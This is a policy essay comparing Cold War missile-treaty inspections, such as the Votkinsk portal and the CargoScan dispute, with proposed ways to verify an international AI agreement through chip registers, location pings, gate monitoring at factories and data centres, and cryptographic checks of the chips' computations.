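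Errors in the register could still be common, because operators constantly replace and move equipment. If they replaced or moved 5 percent of a million chips in a year, the register would receive 50,000 notifications, or about 137 a day, compared with about six a day under New START. Software could easily process that many, and an operator could report a whole server or rack at once. But some notifications would contain mistakes, and a state that wanted to hide chips could claim that its false entries were mistakes too. Negotiators would need to agree how quickly an owner had to explain a mismatch and when an unexplained one would justify a visit.

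A recycler's certificate that an AI chip has been scrapped is much weaker evidence than the witnessed destruction used under the INF Treaty, and a discarded chip may still work. Owners could present old chips in batches, and inspectors could check the serial numbers before a machine shredded the chips.

The register would also need to name the main users of each cluster, since the owner of a chip is often not the one training a model on it. An American rule of November 2026 addresses this gap in export controls by requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia also reportedly requires "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to hand over their customer lists before it allocates any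 chips (Faisal 2026). A secretariat could ask for the same lists, although customers might object to a rival government seeing them.

The secretariat would start with better production figures for chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes than American analysts ever had for the SS-20. It would not have figures that good for chips that Chinese companies design and make in China, such as those in Z.ai's new data centre, unless Beijing opened the factories' records or admitted monitors to the plants. Beijing could likewise object to the American records if it had no way to check Nvidia's figures.

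### Chips sold before the register existed

Millions of chips would already be in use when the register began, and sellers' records would only partly help to trace them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the problem in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can disappear from view at each sale. A chip sold three years ago may since have been resold, or may be sitting broken in a storeroom.

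In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it owned SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The Soviet Union had transferred them before the signing and had not listed them, and the United States accused it of bad faith. A similar dispute could arise under an AI agreement if a party sold or lent chips to a friendly country shortly before the first declaration. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring each side to declare its current holdings and its transfers over perhaps the previous five years.

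Smuggled chips are probably the largest known gap in the existing records. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give only a minimum. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive,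 Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smuggling was taking place.

China could declare these smuggled chips under a treaty, since the companies using them may have records of them even though American records do not include them. But a Chinese company that listed the chips by serial number would help American prosecutors trace the smugglers. Washington might have to promise not to use the declarations in export cases, which Congress would probably dislike. Without that promise, even companies with no plans to violate the treaty would have a good reason to leave chips off the list, and inspectors could not easily distinguish those companies from ones preparing a secret training run.

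Informers could report some of what the records miss. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A similar reward might work less well under a treaty if the informer lived in China and the chips belonged to the Chinese state.

### Checking where chips are

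A register entry records only where a chip is supposed to be. Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET examined five ways of checking where chips actually are: in-person inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and methods in which the chip helps reveal its own position. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, one of the electronic methods, met all four criteria.

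In the ping method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The chip must also prove its identity, usually by signing the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Someone who copied the key could answer from an approved city while the chip was elsewhere.

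The CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell an export official whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it. Pings also cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected, so a treaty would have to require owners to explain prolonged silence.

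Nvidia already has a tool of this type. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). By comparison, Colossus 2 alone has the computing capacity of almost 1.5 million H100s.

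The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require location checks for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the proposed tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

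On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December. The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one permitted method is "periodic" audits, which need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

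Even a strict version would supply only part of a treaty register. The act covers advanced chips that leave the United States or move within and between other countries. It does not cover chips in American data centres, which China would surely want on the list, or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. It would still give both governments some experience of whether location checks work on a large scale.

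### What 10,000 missing chips could do

Suppose that factories have made 1,000,000 chips. Their owners declare 970,000 and produce documents showing that they scrapped 20,000. The remaining 10,000, or 1 percent, are unexplained. Suppose also that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at peak, about as many as an H100, and that a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. If one developer has all the missing chips in a single working cluster, they perform

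10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. It would take about 290 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in the example agreement. An annual reconciliation might miss the whole run, but a quarterly one would reveal the shortage more than six months before the cluster reached the threshold.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Most missing chips would probably be broken, miscounted or scattered among small owners, and they would be of little use for a large run without a fast network to join them. But some of the 20,000 chips certified as scrapped may not have been. If half of those certificates were false, the hidden cluster would have 20,000 chips and could reach the threshold in about 145 days. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips, the original 10,000 would need only about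 8 MW, so they could fit in a building far smaller than the sites Epoch AI finds easy to identify.

To work out how large an error the two governments could tolerate, they could turn the sum round:

tolerable number of missing chips = threshold ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed × seconds before detection)

If the threshold is 10^26 operations and detection takes up to 90 days, about 32,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold before being detected. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are about fourteen times as many as needed, if they are roughly as fast as an H100.

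### Better algorithms and smaller errors

The threshold in that formula stands for the amount of training that produces a model worth worrying about, and this amount is falling. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A secret training run could therefore stay below the example agreement's limit and still produce a leading model.

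Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

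A tenfold cut in the threshold cuts the tolerable error tenfold as well:

| Threshold (operations) | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Chips that could reach it in 90 days | Share of 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 290 days | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 87 days | 9,600 | 1% |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3,200 | 0.3% |

A register that is 99 percent complete looks adequate with a threshold of 10^26, but with a threshold of 10^25 the missing 1 percent could finish a forbidden run in a month. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, negotiators would have to move from the top row to the bottom one in a little over two years. Faster chips have the same effect, because fewer of them can do the same work. Growth in the total number of chips makes the percentages stricter still, since 3,200 chips would be only 0.03 percent of ten million.

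Chips missing from the first declaration could matter more as time went on. Chips age, as missiles do, but new training methods can make an old chip more useful than it was when its owner hid it. A hidden SS-20 missile, by contrast, was no more powerful in 1991 than in 1988.

A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the new figures very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous models. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26. Anthropic also reached its results with methods it does not fully share. A developer with poorer methods would need more chips, although good methods tend to spread and a spy could steal them.

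To set the threshold, the two governments need to know how many missing chips they can tolerate. That depends on how efficiently the other side can train a model, which is among the secrets that AI laboratories guard most closely. A low threshold would be safer, but the governments would then have to monitor many more ordinary training runs.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms. But Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model, or a way to trust a test that its developer had run, because they could not calculate pretraining loss from a list of chips.

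## Continuous monitoring at factory and data-centre gates

A list of weapons stays accurate only if neither side can add to its stock without the other noticing. The INF Treaty banned the production of medium-range missiles, but the Soviet Union kept building long-range ones at a plant that had also made the SS-20. American inspectors lived outside that plant for 21 years and checked what came out. Several proposals for AI agreements would put similar checks at chip factories, to count new chips, and at data centres, to detect when chips arrive or leave.

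### A permitted missile that looked like a banned one

The plant was in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 km east of Moscow that foreigners could not then visit. It had assembled three types of missile that the treaty banned, and it still assembled the long-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, explains how hard it was to tell the SS-25 from the SS-20. Their first stages were alike, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. They differed mainly in their upper stages. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors had to detect this 20 cm difference while the missile was in a closed canister inside a railcar.

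Soviet negotiators proposed letting the inspectors use scanners that could measure every missile through its canister. The treaty also allowed the Americans to pick eight missiles a year and look inside the canister with its end cap off, but this would have been a weak check without a scanner. If the plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random picks would have had only a 16 percent chance of including it.

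The United States had no comparable plant, because it was not building any permitted missile that resembled a banned one. For reciprocity, it let Soviet inspectors monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987 and still made other motors. Both sides could keep inspectors in place for up to 13 years, but they would lose that right earlier if the Soviet Union went a full year without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones.

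### Work at the two gates

Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They could watch the exits day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not go inside.

The plant at Magna covered 185 acres behind a double chain-link fence two miles long and nine feet high. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through each week. Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle that left, but a size limit exempted most vehicles from closer inspection. The United States had to declare any vehicle big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, and send it down a special road to the Soviet inspection area, where inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length limit to 3.25 metres.

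American inspectors at Votkinsk had a 2.5-acre compound beside the railway line, 50 yards from the plant's main exit. Four people worked each shift and also patrolled the plant's 4.7 km perimeter. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each government kept an original of the monthly report. During the first year, the inspectors installed traffic lights, barriers, closed-circuit television and infrared sensors that recorded the outline of passing vehicles.

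Up to 23 of the 30 Americans worked for Hughes Technical Services under a $1.8 million contract. The hosts built permanent housing and the inspecting side paid for it. The Soviet apartments in Utah cost $1.6 million and had a swimming pool and a tennis court. Life at Votkinsk was more confined. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991 and also took turns at the monitoring screens, described 12-hour shifts in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists. To leave the compound she had to apply a day ahead, and the Russians often refused. Relations with the hosts were still warm and led to at least half a dozen marriages, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

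### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans planned to measure the missiles with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable would pull each railcar through the machine, and the image would show the length and diameter of the second stage. The United States did not consider the monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without CargoScan.

In June 1989, after a year of inspections, CargoScan was still not ready. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish the building. The Americans then had to deliver and test the equipment and get Soviet approval again. The two governments signed detailed operating rules on 21 December, and the X-ray source was installed the following month. American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

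In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised new concerns about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the December rules already authorised the system and its procedures, but the Soviets disagreed. They may have worried about the tapes partly for reasons of secrecy, since nearly every image would show a modern missile that the treaty allowed them to keep.

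On 1 March plant officials declared that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets would not move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to hold it in a shelter on the American compound, where inspectors watched it while the two governments conferred. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and would send out others without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviets opened it. Two more railcars left later that day after only a manual inspection.

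US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the procedures. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do everything the December rules allowed. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

The X-ray technology was sound, and engineers later installed a descendant of the machine at the port of Tacoma to inspect commercial cargo. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes that installation. But it had taken almost 21 months from the inspectors' arrival to put an agreed device into regular use. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the record computing capacity of a single AI site would grow eightfold in that time. Negotiators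 for an AI agreement would do well to settle the equipment, its data storage and its safety tests before the treaty takes effect. They would also need a fallback for when a machine is broken or in dispute, like the opening of the canister for the first railcar.

### START I and the end of monitoring at Votkinsk

START I gave the gate at Votkinsk a second purpose. The treaty limited mobile long-range missiles, including spares in storage, instead of banning them, so inspectors now had to count each permitted missile as it left the factory.

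Most of the procedure stayed the same under START. Up to 30 monitors still observed every vehicle and looked inside the large ones, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from DTRA, the American defence agency that ran the site. START did not allow X-ray images, so the monitors measured and looked into every canister instead. They also recorded the unique identifier on each missile for later checks at the bases.

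American monitors also worked at a missile plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, from January to May 1995. Russia had the right to monitor an American plant at Promontory, Utah, but lost it in April 2001, a year after the United States reported that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper missile. INF monitoring ended at Magna and Votkinsk on 31 May 2001. After that, Americans still counted Russian missiles at Votkinsk under START, but no Russians were stationed at an American plant.

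Moscow disliked this arrangement. In December 2009, as START was about to expire, a source close to the talks on its successor told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that the new treaty should leave out plant monitoring because Russia had had no equivalent since 2001 (*Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S*, 2009). The Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December. New START, signed the next year, required each side to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, but did not station inspectors at the gate.

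The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives several reasons for the change besides Russia's complaint. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built dozens of missiles a year, but by the time of New START Russia was adding fewer than ten. An American who had worked at the plant recalled, "We could have months go by without inspecting a missile." The United States had also counted Russian missiles for 15 years and had much less reason to fear a hidden stockpile. Both governments wanted cheaper and simpler inspections.

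In Washington, the two parties blamed each other for the loss of monitoring at Votkinsk. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials felt bound by a proposal the Bush administration had sent to Moscow in 2008, which left Votkinsk out. Paula DeSutter, who had overseen verification under President Bush, replied that his proposal did not limit missiles and so did not need to count them, and that Obama's team could have added the monitoring back. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis found that suggestion astonishing. A Republican Senate aide feared that Russia might deploy hundreds of missiles undetected.

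Counting AI chips at the factory gate would become more valuable, because factories are making more of them every year. The argument against monitoring based on low production would therefore not apply, but the complaint about one-sided monitoring still would. Negotiators could face that complaint as soon as they chose which factories to watch.

### Counting chips at the factory

An AI chip goes through several plants before anyone can use it. A fabrication plant, or "fab", makes the processor by printing circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from other factories. Testing firms check the packaged chip, and server makers build it into a machine.

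Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that monitoring chip production is feasible because so few companies can do the work. TSMC dominates both the fabrication and packaging of AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory for these chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, of which six would track chip production but only three would send inspectors to the fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could enforce a limit on the number of chips made or check that a fab made only authorised designs.

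Chips, like missiles, come from a small number of producers, but they are too small for inspectors to screen shipments by size. Soviet inspectors at Magna could ignore anything shorter than 3.25 metres. At a fab, no size limit would let inspectors ignore most of the traffic. A standard wafer carrier, a plastic box that one person can lift, holds 25 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 60 large AI processors, so one box could contain about 1,500, including any faulty ones. Many fabs also make processors for phones and other products, and inspectors could not easily tell these from AI processors by looking at a box of wafers.

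The packaging plant is a better place for a gate. The processor is of little use for large-scale training until it has its memory, and the finished product can carry a serial number. Inspectors could also compare the output with deliveries from the memory factories, because each type of chip uses a fixed number of stacks:

unexplained memory stacks = stacks delivered − stacks still in store − stacks per chip × (finished chips + spoiled chips)

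Suppose a chip needs eight memory stacks, memory makers deliver 8.2 million stacks in a quarter, and the packaging plants have none left in stock. The plants report 980,000 finished chips and 20,000 spoiled ones, which account for 8 million stacks. The other 200,000 could have gone into 25,000 unreported chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, that would be nearly eight times the number a developer would need to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days. To hide them, a packaging plant and a memory maker would both have to falsify their records. The check would fail if another company made suitable memory at an unmonitored factory.

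Inspectors would need to confirm that chips matched their labels. They could test chips at random, much as the Americans at Votkinsk could choose which canisters to open. If 1 percent of the chips had false labels, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The sample size would hardly depend on how many chips the factory made, so this method suits mass production well. But if a factory made ten million chips, 1 percent would be 100,000. To have the same chance of catching 10,000 falsely labelled chips, or 0.1 percent, inspectors would need to test about 3,000.

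At ten million chips a year, the plants would ship about 27,000 a day. Inspectors with measuring tapes could not check that many, but factories already use machines to read serial numbers, and inspectors could install their own readers and seal the crates. They would then spend most of their time making sure the readers were accurate and had not been tampered with, and investigating mismatches.

The location of the plants would be harder to deal with. Most of the monitored gates would be in Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States and China could not consent to inspections on their behalf. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under a three-way agreement with the United States, and suggests a similar arrangement for chips. If the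 agreement covered only plants in the United States and China, inspectors would watch the factories on which Chinese developers increasingly rely but miss the Taiwanese ones that supply most American developers. Beijing would have the same objection to one-sided monitoring that Moscow had in 2009, and a stronger case, because the United States had stopped making such missiles by then, while American developers would still be getting new chips.

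Monitoring at gates would also come too late for existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 4.5 million have no named owner in Epoch AI's data. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year after monitoring began, the older chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years, although better algorithms could offset some of that decline.

A state might also build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today for leading AI chips because the plants are too large and complicated, but they expect it to become easier if smaller numbers of simpler chips are enough to break a rule. Their optimism about production is strictly technical, and they do not examine commercial and legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's work.

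### Guarding the entrances of a data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes gates at data centres and cites START's monitoring rules as a precedent. All equipment, especially AI chips, would enter and leave through entrances that both sides monitor. The paper judges that data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if inspectors could share control of them. It estimates that states could have such a system working in less than two years. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside the building, pointed at the chips, to see whether anyone added, removed or altered them.

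A fence is useful only if there is no other way out and no hidden space inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do with the buildings they inspect. This could reveal a hidden room full of undeclared computers. The best time to look would be during construction, before walls and floors covered everything, but inspectors would then have to work on a site with thousands of workers and a fence that kept moving. Many of the largest campuses would be building sites for years, because their owners install chips in one building while they put up the next.

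Inspectors could manage the number of chips passing through the gate. Nvidia sells some of its chips in racks of 72, each weighing more than a tonne. A campus with 500,000 such chips would need about 7,000 racks. If they arrived over a year, inspectors would count about 19 racks a day. If the operator later replaced 5 percent of the chips each year, about 68 chips would leave and 68 would arrive on an average day. Magna had 60 to 70 vehicles a day. The Soviet inspectors there checked only what left, but a data centre would need checks in both directions, because incoming chips could add undeclared capacity and outgoing chips could supply a secret site.

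Individual chips are harder to control than racks, because a technician could carry several in a rucksack. Searches of bags and vehicles, combined with cameras and surprise counts of serial numbers, would probably detect the removal of thousands of chips, which is the scale that matters for training. A theft of ten chips might go unnoticed without doing much harm.

Data is harder to stop at a gate than missiles, because a smuggler needs to get only one copy out. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. The inspectors at Votkinsk never had to search people, because a missile is too large to carry. Inspectors at a data centre might need to scan everyone who left, and a determined person could still get a card through. Operators could reduce the risk by banning personal devices and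 shredding failed drives on site. But if the host state were itself trying to break the agreement, the guards and technicians could all be helping the smuggler.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that would copy all data passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world, so that a developer could not secretly send out the results of a forbidden run. The design assumes that other measures prevent anyone from bringing in a hidden transmitter. Inspectors at the gate would have to do part of that job by screening for small radios as well as chips and drives, though they are much less likely to succeed at this than at counting racks.

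### Staff, cost and delay

Each government had to staff only one gate under the INF Treaty. An AI agreement could need far more:

| Coverage | Sites | Resident inspectors, at 30 per site |
|---|---|---|
| One missile plant, as under the INF Treaty | 1 | 30 |
| Sites in Epoch AI's database | 99 | 2,970 |
| All data centres above 10 MW, estimated in 2023 | 335–1,325 | 10,050–39,750 |

The last row uses an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The estimate includes data centres that do no AI work, but it probably misses many sites in China and many that companies run for their own use. According to Harahan, early plans for the entire American side of the INF inspections, including escorts for Soviet teams, called for up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

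*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres and chip plants as possible now but very labour-intensive, and notes that visits alone cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident teams would fill the gaps between visits but need even more labour. Much of the work at Votkinsk already consisted of watching screens in a small metal building. Cameras and automatic readers could let a few people supervise several sites from an office in the host country, with a team ready to drive out when a seal broke or a camera failed.

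Negotiators could also reduce the number of gates to monitor by requiring owners to move their chips into fewer buildings. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty on superintelligence requires this. That treaty has a particular need for it because it would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. If a site just over that limit had a team as large as Votkinsk's, it would have more inspectors than chips. The example agreement would need far fewer gates because it targets only very large training runs.

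Money should not be the main obstacle at the largest sites, where the equipment costs billions of dollars and 30 salaries would add very little. Delay could be more expensive. The railcar at Votkinsk was held for eight days while two governments argued about it. Holding 10,000 AI chips for that long would lose their owner about $3.8 million if each could have been rented out for $2 an hour. An operator who lost that much over a faulty scanner would complain to its government, which could use the complaint as an excuse to restrict the inspectors. Rules for a chip gate could let disputed equipment go into service under seal and camera until the dispute was settled, with a right to remove it later.

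### The same chips, different work

Inspectors at Votkinsk could determine whether a railcar leaving the plant held an SS-20, which would have meant that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Identifying an AI chip does not show whether a rule has been broken, because the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work.

A count of the chips inside sets an upper limit on how much training a site could have done, which may be enough for a small site. At 40 percent of peak speed, 2,000 chips as fast as an H100 would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors who trusted the count would not need to know what the chips were doing, provided the owner could not link them to chips elsewhere. A site with 100,000 such chips would need only 29 days, and Colossus 2 would need two days. At sites this large, inspectors could learn from an accurate count only that a forbidden run is possible,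 which both governments already knew.

Monitoring at the gate also gives little warning if a state decides to abandon the agreement. A country that expelled inspectors from a data centre could start a forbidden run the same day on chips they had already counted, whereas a country that expelled them from a missile plant would still have needed time to build more missiles. The draft treaty on superintelligence acknowledges this danger. Its commentary estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, but the draft lets existing chips remain in use and relies on other checks to show what they are doing.

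## Checking what the chips compute

A person walking through a data centre cannot tell training from inference, because the same racks do both. The two also overlap. In the later stages of training, a model spends much of its time attempting practice problems, which is inference, and the operator uses the results to adjust it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that simple readings such as power draw may help distinguish training from inference, but that they are too coarse to show that a state is keeping the rules.

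Inspectors would do better with a record of the chips' work that the operator could not alter later, and a way to test that record without reading it. The most detailed plan for this is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, offers the plan as a working draft for specialists to correct, and nobody has built the whole system.

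Cankaya wants evidence about every forward pass, which is a single passage of data through a model. Totals, such as the share of chips doing training, reveal little about which model ran or for what purpose. The example agreement requires less evidence, because inspectors need to check only how large each training run was and whether the operator declared it. But they would still have to add up each run's size from records they could trust.

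### From the cable to the fingerprint

When a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a letter, the request reaches a group of chips through an optical fibre, and the answer goes back the same way. A network tap on that fibre copies everything that passes, without separating the letter from other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands.

The tap puts each batch of data through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in a letter, for example, would produce a completely different string. Nobody has a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find different data that gives the same string. The string is therefore a cryptographic commitment, which hides the data but exposes any later change to it.

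The inspecting side receives only these fingerprints. The operator keeps on site either the original data or enough information to reproduce it exactly, and may also write a manifest describing what each group of fingerprints covers, such as an answer to a customer or a file download. Unlike the INF memorandum, a list of fingerprints reveals only that certain records exist, which the inspecting side can then ask to have checked.

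The operator gets a copy of every outgoing fingerprint and can recalculate it to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, adds a gateway device that standardises the timing and format of the traffic, so that neither side can use them to pass hidden messages. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

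### Recomputing a sample

Later, the inspecting side picks some fingerprints at random and asks for a check. The operator feeds the original data into computers in an isolated room inside the data centre. The room has one link for incoming requests and another for outgoing verdicts. The computers then do the following:

1. They calculate the fingerprints again and compare them with the ones the tap sent.
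2. They reassemble the data and compare it with the manifest.
3. They run the declared model on the same input to see whether it gives the recorded output.
4. They apply the agreed rule, for example that the work was inference or that the model was on an approved list.
5. They compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

If all is well, the inspecting side may receive only the fingerprints it asked about. If something is wrong, it may receive the fingerprints of the suspicious records, but not their contents.

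Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the operator cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its fingerprint, the operator has failed the check outright. If the model gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. If the computers in the room produce conflicting results, no verdict leaves the room and the conflict must be investigated.

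The third step is hard because AI chips round off their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. A computer that keeps only three digits, for example, gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A large model does billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips and how many requests the chips handle together. Cankaya argues that an operator who logs these details can make it possible to repeat the computation exactly. Only the number of requests changes constantly during inference, and it can be logged as a single number. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results however many requests the chips process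 at once, reportedly with little loss of speed.

To check training, inspectors could use checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the operator saves along the way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes picking two neighbouring checkpoints and repeating the training between them. If an operator saved 1,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^26 operations, each segment would contain 10^23 operations. A rack of 72 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would take 40 days to repeat one segment. Inspectors would therefore have to check much smaller pieces, perhaps a single adjustment of the model, and the operator would have to save enough data to recreate any of them.

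A matching result also does not prove that the operator did the work as declared. Inspectors would need further tests, such as checking that training began from random values the operator could not have chosen. Researchers have tried only a few of these tests.

### Each side's own computers

The United States and China would struggle to agree on a computer for the isolated room. A modern chip is so complicated that inspectors could miss a hidden flaw even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

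Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own cluster. The room would hold at least three small clusters from different suppliers: one the operator trusts, one the inspecting side trusts and one from a third party. All three receive the same data and must reach the same verdict. The inspecting side can rely on the verdict because its own cluster took part, and the operator can rely on the secrecy because anything leaving the room must first pass the operator's equipment.

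The parts that both sides must trust contain no computer chips. A fibre splitter, which sends the same light down two paths, can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, and either side can examine it under a microscope. Other optical parts let light through in only one direction. The arrangement resembles the information barriers that nuclear researchers built for warheads. Those barriers measure something secret and show only an agreed result.

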